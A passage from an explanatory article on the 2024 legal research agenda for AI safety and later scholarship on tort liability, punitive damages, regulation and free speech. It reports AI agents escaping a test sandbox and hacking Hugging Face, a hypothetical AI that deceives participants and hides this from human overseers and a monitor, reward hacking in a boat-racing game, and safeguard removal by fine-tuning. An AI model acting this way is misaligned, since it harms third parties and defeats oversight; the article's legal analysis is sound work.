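# "Open Questions in Law and AI Safety": the 2024 legal research agenda and the answers given since

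## The article, its authors and its 64 questions

*Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* is a research agenda for legal scholars. It consists of 64 questions about how law could reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and a short essay on why lawyers should try to answer them. Lawfare, an American online publication on law and national security, published it on 11 March 2024. Its eight authors are Yonathan Arbel, Ryan Copus, Kevin Frazier, Noam Kolt, Alan Rozenshtein, Peter Salib, Chinmayi Sharma and Matthew Tokson. All are legal academics, Kolt at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the others in the United States. The questions that depend on one country's law are about US law.

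AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, developed mainly in computer science and philosophy. Legal scholars had written about the ethical use of AI and the safety of particular systems, but Arbel and colleagues wanted a field of law concerned with frontier models and AI agents. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and AI agents are systems that plan and carry out actions as well as answer questions.

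### From a workshop to a list

The agenda began in August 2023, when more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The article that followed also announced the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), a network for scholars to discuss draft papers. The Center for AI Safety offered computing power to lawyers whose research needed it. People who attend such a meeting already take the danger from AI seriously, and Arbel and colleagues concede that their list of questions reflects a small group at a single meeting.

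The participants agreed that AI will have large effects on the whole of society, though they differed on how large and how soon. They also agreed that these effects include a risk of large-scale harm, through means such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks, warfare and mass surveillance, and that this risk will probably grow as systems become more capable and autonomous unless regulation restrains it. Finally, they agreed that lawyers have a distinctive role in reducing the risk.

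Most of the essay's argument rests on the third proposition. Arbel and colleagues say that lawyers already deal with a form of the central problem of AI safety in their own work. Lawyers are used to private incentives that conflict with the public good, they write rules for complex systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and they have long experience of ex ante regulation and ex post liability.

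Ex ante regulation means rules that apply before any harm occurs. A statute might forbid a company to release a frontier model until it has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, or might require a licence to train one. Ex post liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, usually because a court orders it. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent legal research organisation, points out that liability can fit the remedy to the harm that occurred. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. It is weaker for harm on the scale the workshop had in mind, because a court cannot collect compensation from a company that the catastrophe has bankrupted. Ex ante rules avoid that problem, but whoever writes them has to know in advance what to forbid.

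### What the list contains

Arbel and colleagues give two different definitions of safety. When they report what the workshop agreed, they limit safety concerns to large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom". A few paragraphs later, they define AI safety as covering short- and long-term risks to life, bodily integrity, individual autonomy and the environment, and do not require the harm to be large-scale. The first question on the list uses the narrower definition again.

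A question about pollution from training AI systems fits the wide definition but hardly fits the narrow one. The same is true of a question about somebody injuring a single person with an AI tool. The question of how to share the gains from AI fairly, which appears under tax law, doesn't fit either definition very well. The authors included all three, so the list covers much more than catastrophe.

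The article opens with ten background questions. These include whether the law should regulate the engineer, the company or the system, at what stage between research and everyday use the law should intervene, and how anyone can audit a system that may be impossible to understand or even deceptive. The other 54 questions fall into 11 fields of law and policy.

| Field | Questions | One of them, in paraphrase |
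|---|---|---|
| Constitutional and administrative law | 9 | How far may the states, as opposed to the federal government, regulate AI development? |
| National security and military law | 8 | When does an AI system's action on foreign territory amount to an act of war? |
| International law | 6 | Could agreements among many states slow an AI race? |
| Private law | 6 | Who should pay when an AI system without a human user does damage? |
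| Tax law | 5 | Could taxes make developers bear the cost of unsafe systems? |
| Criminal law and procedure | 4 | Do criminal penalties help to keep AI development responsible? |
| Political economy | 4 | How far can the public trust companies to regulate themselves? |
| Corporate law and financial regulation | 4 | Does limited liability encourage the release of dangerous systems? |
| Antitrust law | 3 | Would competitors break the law by agreeing to pause? |
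| Intellectual property law | 3 | Do patents and similar rights reward safety research well enough? |
| Environmental law | 2 | How should liability work when an autonomous system harms the environment? |

The three largest fields contain 23 of the 54 questions and mostly concern what governments may do, at home or towards one another. Private law has only six questions, but they cover both who pays for harm and whether an AI system could sign contracts or bear liability itself.

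Some of the sharpest questions are in the small fields. One is whether some other reward would work better than a patent for techniques that make AI safer. A patent lets the inventor exclude everyone else, but the public benefits from a safety technique when every company uses it. Another question concerns a tax on unsafe systems. Such a tax would charge a developer for the risk while it exists, whereas liability applies only after damage occurs. But a tax authority would have to measure the risk, and there is no agreed way to do so. Among the international questions, the one about slowing an AI race has become more pressing. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology companies' own leaders make urgent international legal efforts necessary.

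### Alignment as a principal-agent problem

The boldest reason for involving lawyers concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Arbel and colleagues call it "another iteration of the principal-agent problem". A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose interests differ from hers and whom she cannot fully supervise. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and clients with their lawyers. Much of contract, company and employment law exists to manage it.

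The first private-law question on the list is what alignment researchers can learn from the theory of incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Hadfield, had already compared alignment to incomplete contracting at length, so the question had a partial answer six years before it was published.

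They start with the complete contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's aims, but in practice nobody can write one. People fail to foresee events, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. The designer of an AI system meets the same obstacles in writing a reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour. Alignment requires the score for every pair of state and action to match how much the people concerned value that action in that state, but the designer can consider only the pairs that come to mind. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment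 Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, where the pairs are inputs and outputs, too many for anyone to list.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so such failures shouldn't be dismissed as bad engineering. They think the useful question is how to design well despite misspecification, and that economics can help answer it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strongly rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will teach to the test, so a fixed salary may serve the pupils better. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car might deliberately reward speed less than they could, so that a weaker and noisier reward for accommodating other drivers still has some effect.

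In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, an agent has less reason to gather information when its principal has both the right and the knowledge to overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that a sufficiently strategic AI system might respond to what it believes its overseers know, as well as to how often they have intervened before.

A human agent has interests of her own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the system acts on the reward it was given, so its interests still conflict with the designer's whenever that reward differs from what the designer meant. This seems right, and it means the comparison still explains why alignment is hard.

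Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, might lose her job and reputation, or would feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like this one implied terms, and courts and shared customs supply them when a contract doesn't cover a situation. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it moves has no implied terms, so it will ignore the vase.

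Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution to alignment must draw on norms from outside the reward function. The system would have to predict whether the community around it would condemn an action, and count that against the action. They do not propose a fixed code of values, because the right answer changes with the setting. For example, nobody would mind the robot breaking the vase if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

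Prediction of this kind has become much easier since 2018, because developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Making the prediction govern what the system does is harder, and a lawyer's usual tools help less with this than Arbel and colleagues imply. Damages, dismissal and disgrace depend on a person having money, a career or a conscience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves think external penalties would be difficult to apply to AI.

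Two of the agenda's authors, Salib and Kolt, have since worked on this gap from different directions. Salib is interested in "law as an alignment technology", according to Forethought's profile page, *Peter Salib*. The idea is that powerful AI systems with legal rights and duties of their own would have something to lose. Kolt and Hadfield both contributed to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), part of a young line of research that applies legal rules and methods to alignment.

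### After March 2024

Arbel and colleagues promised to update the list periodically, but in December 2025 the online article still carried no notice of an update. CLAIR did begin operating. Salib is its executive co-director, and Silicon Flatirons' *Yonathan Arbel* lists Arbel as a co-director. In September 2025 the two gave an introductory talk on catastrophic AI risk, which Harvard Law School announced as *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025). In February 2026 they and Simon Goldstein published an article on how to tell AI agents apart for liability purposes. LawAI lists the article among its research.

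New agendas appeared instead of updates. In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) ask what rules should bind a government that builds frontier models itself, how the law should treat a model that its developer uses internally but has not released, and which legal tasks people should never hand over to "AI lawyers". The 64 questions barely touch these matters. Rozenshtein, who is now on leave from the University of Minnesota and working at the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote another agenda in May 2026, on the executive branch's use of AI. LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* gives its subtitle as "An Emerging Research Agenda", the same as the 2024 article's.

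The 2024 list also had an older model, a research agenda published in 2021 by the Legal Priorities Project, which later became LawAI. That agenda was based on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and it treated AI as one subject alongside biotechnology and the design of political institutions. Readers don't need to accept longtermism to use the 2024 list. A tax lawyer can go straight to the questions on tax law, which probably makes the list better for recruiting researchers, though it doesn't rank the questions by importance.

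The field has attracted recruits. LawAI received 638 applications for its research fellowships in 2024 and 6,089 in 2025. A new winter programme explains part of the increase, but the summer fellowship alone drew 4,971. Over 2025 the institute grew from 20 to 28 staff and spent $5.1 million. The subject is also being taught. Frazier compiled Open Casebook's *A template syllabus* for a 16-week course on AI risk that other teachers can adapt, and Harvard Law Bulletin's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026) describes a Harvard course on law's role in regulating AI. The application figures measure interest in the field and are a poor guide to how many of the 64 questions anyone has answered.

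### Research or political will

AI safety may lack political will rather than answers. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an advocate of AI regulation argues that good safety practices already exist but nobody applies or enforces them, because most policymakers do not believe in the problem. By the advocate's rough estimate, at least a third of the policymakers met at international forums have not reached even the lowest stage of awareness. Legislatures are somewhat further along. According to the same piece, 40 sitting members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), up from a handful in early 2023.

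LawAI's own figures give the objection some support, because they show a funding gap between government and industry that more legal scholarship will not close. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body with a central role in AI oversight, runs on roughly $10 million a year, while Meta reportedly offered a single researcher €190 million.

In *What lawyers can do for AI safety* (July 2026), a barrister accepts the objection but replies that lawyers have access to legislators, judges and the media, and know how to build political will. This is a good argument for involving lawyers, but hardly supports writing research agendas. Hernandez (2026), in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, also accepts much of the objection, but points to the people who have to put existing law into practice. Company lawyers can write tighter contracts and question a supplier's safety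 claims only if they understand the technology. The bootcamp trained 19 senior professionals from 12 jurisdictions.

A stronger reply is that political will is uneven, and some legal institutions can act without much of it. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) sees a political opening for the American states if Congress does not act, though whether a state can use it depends partly on constitutional questions on the list. Courts must decide the cases brought before them, so when an injured person sues an AI developer, the judge has to rule under existing law, whatever the legislature thinks about AI. If there is no precedent on a point, a careful article may well influence the ruling, so research on liability can take effect through individual lawsuits. The objection still largely holds for licensing and treaties, where a legislature or government has to act first.

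## Making developers pay after harm

In the agenda, Arbel and colleagues ask how liability imposed after harm occurs could limit large-scale risks. They also ask who should be liable when a person causes harm using an AI system, and who should be liable when the system had no human user. Another question is how limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, affects the release of dangerous systems.

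Most of the answers come from tort law, which lets an injured person sue over a wrong other than a broken contract. Tort law matters for frontier models because few other rules govern them in the United States.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most tort claims are for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her a loss that the law recognises. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

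Breach is usually the hardest part to prove. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the injured person must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, and that courts do not accept "don't build the system" as one.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took reasonable care. In Weil's example from *Your AI Breaks It?*, a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand owes you compensation however good the cage was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks courts could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way. Makers of defective products also face partly strict liability, but no state court has clearly decided whether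 software is a product.

A person who uses an AI system to hurt somebody is liable under the ordinary rules. Whether the companies behind the system must pay too is an open question. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in December 2025 involves roughly this situation. It alleges that a chatbot endorsed a psychotic user's belief that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he killed her. Courts have so far given little guidance. A federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties settled in January 2026, before any final ruling on responsibility.

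Often one company trains a model, another adapts it to a task and a third sells it. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says the victim could potentially sue all three. In most states, the victim may collect the full damages from any company found liable, and that company can then recover the others' shares from them. In other states, each company owes only its own share, so if one is bankrupt, the victim bears the shortfall.

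### When the harm exceeds what anyone can pay

Ordinary damages are meant to leave the victim as well off as before the injury. A developer that expects to pay them has a reason to spend money on safety, but only to prevent harm it could pay for. Weil told Filan that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

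Suppose a developer could raise at most $50 billion from its assets and insurers. An accident causing $50 billion in damage would ruin it, and so would one causing $5 trillion. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that the company therefore has no financial reason to stop the smaller accident from turning into the larger one.

Limited liability extends the problem to shareholders, who keep the gains if a risky release succeeds but lose only their investment if it ends in disaster. The rule therefore encourages dangerous releases when the possible harm exceeds the company's value. Abolishing it would help only up to a point, because shareholders' personal wealth would not cover the worst cases either, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction.

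### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes that if courts can't make a developer pay after a catastrophe, they should make it pay for the risk of one earlier, in near-miss cases, where a failure did limited harm but could have done far more. They would do this by awarding punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss to punish or deter.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and the weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total.

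The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would add this sum as punitive damages, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The damages depend on the 0.2% figure. To set it, the jury would have to estimate the risk a reasonable developer would have seen at deployment, and rival experts would give it different estimates. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't lean consistently one way, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds, correctly, that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and must do so before they have seen the system fail. But a regulator can require a cheap precaution without deciding whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.02%, while in Weil's scheme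 that difference changes the bill from $2 billion to $200 million.

The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle, because Weil's punitive award is 200 times the compensatory one. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation. According to the blog Zalma on Insurance, the Court thought that punitive awards above a single-digit multiple would seldom be constitutional. At nine to one, the trial participants could collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what Weil's reasoning requires.

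Weil acknowledges the difficulty and notes that some precedents support high multiples. The Supreme Court's test may also allow a large award. According to the law firm Proskauer, courts compare the punitive award with the "actual or potential harm" to the plaintiff. If the $2 billion counted as potential harm, the ratio would be about one to one. But almost all the damage in a trillion-dollar catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiffs, so this reading seems strained.

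Punitive damages also require malice or recklessness under current law, and most AI accidents would involve neither. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

### How often near misses happen

The clinical-trial example leaves out the chance that no near miss occurs. If only one in ten such deployments leads to a lawsuit of this kind, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs everyone else $2 billion.

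Weil's general formula can correct for this. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives the punitive award to one plaintiff as:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was *expected* to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and can be set to 1 for now.

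If a near miss happens one time in ten, the expected compensable harm is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million. Each plaintiff's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives a tenth of the $2 billion expected loss, or $200 million. The 100 plaintiffs together receive $20 billion. The developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying that amount, so its expected payment is $2 billion, equal to the expected loss.

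However, Weil then suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has done, since its developer will presumably withdraw it after the failure. That makes CT $10 million instead of $1 million, which brings the award back down to $2 billion and undoes the correction.

Keeping to the definition restores the incentive but makes the other problems worse. The punitive award is now $20 billion, which is 2,000 times the compensation and twice the insurance limit that Weil mentioned to Filan. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be, and if they are rare enough, the developer can't pay the award either. In the discussion below his summary of the proposal, Weil concedes that the scheme would not work very well if developers expected few warning shots.

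The last fraction in the formula is there because a developer might train away the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the catastrophic risk untouched. Weil would have courts award more where preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduces the larger risk. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, the link (EP) is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. This is the right thing to measure, but courts have no established way to do it, and Weil has asked AI safety researchers to develop methods.

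His full paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also considers paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund and requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The paper is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027 under a new title. An advantage of compulsory insurance is that the developer pays for risk as soon as it deploys a system, and can't deploy one that no insurer will cover. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation. Compulsory insurance also has the near-miss problem, because an insurer that expects few lawsuits will charge a low premium.

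### Innovation and the nuclear precedent

Weil wrote his 2024 article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. They worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil answers that strict liability should discourage a project only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. If AI brings the public benefits that developers can't charge for, he argues, the government should subsidise them directly through grants, tax credits or prizes.

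He also argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods. Under negligence, a developer can avoid liability by following established practice, even though that practice isn't good enough for frontier models.

The three had also suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It capped the liability of nuclear power producers and required them to insure themselves up to the cap, which in effect left the public to bear any larger loss. Strict safety regulation accompanied the cap. Weil thinks this arrangement makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control the risk that the cap leaves with the public. Nobody can yet write such safety rules for arbitrarily capable AI, and a cap would remove the developer's reason to worry about the worst outcomes. This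 seems a strong objection to copying the cap, but a weaker one to copying the compulsory insurance.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan has since published a long defence of negligence in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Much of the defence relies on the fact that AI benefits people who don't pay for it. For example, a model might help thousands of hospitals secure their computers and also help a few criminals attack them. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage from the attacks but can't charge everyone who gains from better security, so it may withhold a model that does more good than harm. In a negligence case, the court can consider those benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. Weil's subsidies would solve the problem in theory, but only if the government paid them and got the amounts roughly right.

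Negligence can also cover a developer that uses a dangerous model internally, fails to protect it from theft, or gives it away, whereas products liability is hard to apply to harm from a model that nobody sold.

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law seldom protects people against purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may owe nothing, because it had no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would then have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be illegal for a person to do.

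The other proposal is a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone, but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version would largely answer Weil's complaint that breach is too hard to prove, but wouldn't help with a harm that nobody can pay for.

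Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that a similar test in products liability could punish safety work. If a developer instructs a car not to crash, every crash departs from the intended design and so counts as a malfunction, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". Ramakrishnan's milder version carries less of this risk, because the developer can still show the jury that it took care. But one of Ramakrishnan's suggested definitions of a malfunction, behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, raises the same problem.

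The article's most serious warning is that every form of liability discourages developers from investigating dangers and publishing what they find, because the findings may become evidence against them. Weil's scheme would probably strengthen this effect, since an internal memo that put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% could cost the company $2 billion. Weil would also make developers pay for risks they *should* have known about, which makes ignorance less useful, but it is hard to prove what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

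Ramakrishnan defends tort law but concedes that no change to liability rules can fully solve this problem, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check developers' safety work in advance.

### The Hugging Face breach

The question about harm without a human user stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law firm DWT (2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

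Hugging Face would have difficulty establishing duty, the first element of a negligence claim. The costs of an intrusion, such as investigation, repairs and lost business, are mostly financial, and negligence law protects against financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan's enriched duty would help Hugging Face because breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it.

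To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable developer would have contained the agents better. The escape itself is some evidence of this, and under the malfunction doctrine it might be enough to reach a jury. Without that doctrine, Hugging Face would need expert witnesses and OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI could argue that it took every reasonable precaution and the agents got out anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

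Causation looks easier to prove, because OpenAI itself reported that its agents carried out the attack. OpenAI might still argue that their conduct was unforeseeable. A California statute now prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, which would weaken that argument where California law applies. For the last element, loss, Hugging Face would have to prove what the breach cost it. That sum could be small compared with the harm 700 coordinated agents might have done elsewhere, and Weil's punitive damages are meant to cover the difference.

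Products liability fits the case badly because OpenAI was testing the models and had not sold them to the people the models harmed. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would fit better if a court accepted that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous.

Criminal law is even weaker, because the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, no person had the necessary intent. Weil has warned that existing law might hold nobody responsible for an agent's conduct, even where the same conduct by a person might be criminal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

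The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm is more hopeful about civil courts. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law is flexible enough to provide a basis for accountability. He nevertheless urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

### Liability in Washington

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build". On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, without specifying the consequences for those that fail to. But the administration is relying on existing liability law, and courts have not yet worked out the relevant rules. *Trump's AI Liability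 Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) points out that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies have to be.

Members of Congress have proposed three ways of filling the gaps. One is the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products. Its sponsors want people to be able to sue an AI company as parents can sue the maker of a defective toy, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The classification would settle the dispute over whether software is a product, and would help chatbot users more obviously than a company in Hugging Face's position.

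Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded to the hacking incidents with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its main terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they knew or should have known their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

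The standard for developers is close to negligence, which largely avoids the problem of intent but would expose people to criminal punishment for carelessness. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the main dispute would probably be whether the test environment's isolation was a reasonable safeguard.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so a victim of a rogue agent would no longer have to prove breach. But strict liability alone does not enable a bankrupt company to pay, so the draft's central rule does not solve the problem of uninsurable risk that Weil identified.

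In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026), Rossini still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially concerning the developers of the underlying models.

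## Regulating before harm, and the legal limits on it

Ex ante regulation could address harm that no developer can pay for. A US legislature writing such rules has to decide whom they bind, and the Constitution limits what they can require. Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that would rather restrain themselves by agreement with each other.

### Engineer, company, model or use

American regulators have mostly dealt with AI one use at a time. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, calls this approach "context-specific" and contrasts it with the European Union's "horizontal" approach, which imposes uniform duties to address causes of harm common to all AI. One advantage of regulating by use is that the agency in charge already knows the field, as a medical regulator knows diagnosis. The agency also has no reason to burden developers of unrelated products, such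 as chess programs.

*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argues that the law should regulate AI as a technology, as well as its applications. A shorter version opens with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model that Meta had trained for about $5 million refused to help a user obtain live 1918 influenza virus. The researchers then removed its safeguards with roughly $200 of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. An agency that oversees hospitals or banks would have had no occasion to step in. Someone would have had to act before Meta released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The argument is good for dangers that are not tied to a particular use, but less persuasive for problems such as biased hiring software, where an employment regulator probably knows more than an AI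 regulator would.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, traces the problem to the engineers who build AI and proposes licensing them as a profession. A professional body would write codes of conduct and technical guidelines, and could suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who broke them. According to a piece in Lawfare, courts would also judge an engineer's decisions by a malpractice standard, which is based on what is customary in the profession. The legal scholar Bryan Choi had already suggested malpractice liability for software engineers but, as Sharma notes, did not call for licences.

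A licence would give an engineer a reason to refuse dangerous work, and some protection if she did. But executives usually decide whether to release a model, and hundreds of people may have worked on it. The malpractice standard is also based on established practice, the same problem Weil sees in negligence, so Sharma's scheme depends on the profession raising its own standards quickly.

California chose to regulate the companies that develop AI models. Its SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The statute doesn't require anyone to get a licence to build or release a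 model.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, also regulates companies but relies more on what they spend. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, its top tier covers developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Only these developers would have to give a licensed outside auditor continuing access to their safety work. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. A company that found a cheap way to build an equally dangerous model would therefore escape the strictest duties.

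### Free speech

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts are even more suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before somebody speaks. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a law that restricts what chatbots may say, or that requires a licence to release one, would be hard to defend in court.

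Salib, who co-wrote the agenda, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that these tests don't apply, because there is no protected speaker. An AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it so that it can produce almost any statement, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse, so its output doesn't express the developer's views the way a video game expresses its designers' ideas. The user who asks a question isn't the author of the answer either. Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak and listen, so a regulator would still have to justify restrictions.

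The best reply comes from *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), in which Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the Constitution protects AI output mainly because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in speaking for themselves. The Supreme Court upheld a right of this kind in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material and did not need to find that the foreign senders had any.

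*Lamont* is a serious problem for Salib's argument, though it doesn't settle how much protection listeners should get when no person is speaking to them. The answer may matter less for the worst dangers than for milder ones, because a narrow ban on instructions for making a pandemic virus might survive even strict scrutiny, given how strong the government's interest is. A broad rule against manipulative chatbots probably wouldn't survive that test.

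The main court case on this question so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case against Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's argument remained available. The case later settled with both points undecided, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

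Rules about releasing weights raise a separate problem of free speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech, but applied a more lenient test to regulation of what the code does. Weights seem easier to regulate than ordinary code, because programmers read code to learn from one another, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. A licensing scheme would still have to deal with the law on prior restraint.

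Disclosure rules can also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation, because it probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. SB 53's safety plans are more technical, so that ruling would help a challenger only slightly.

### What the states may do

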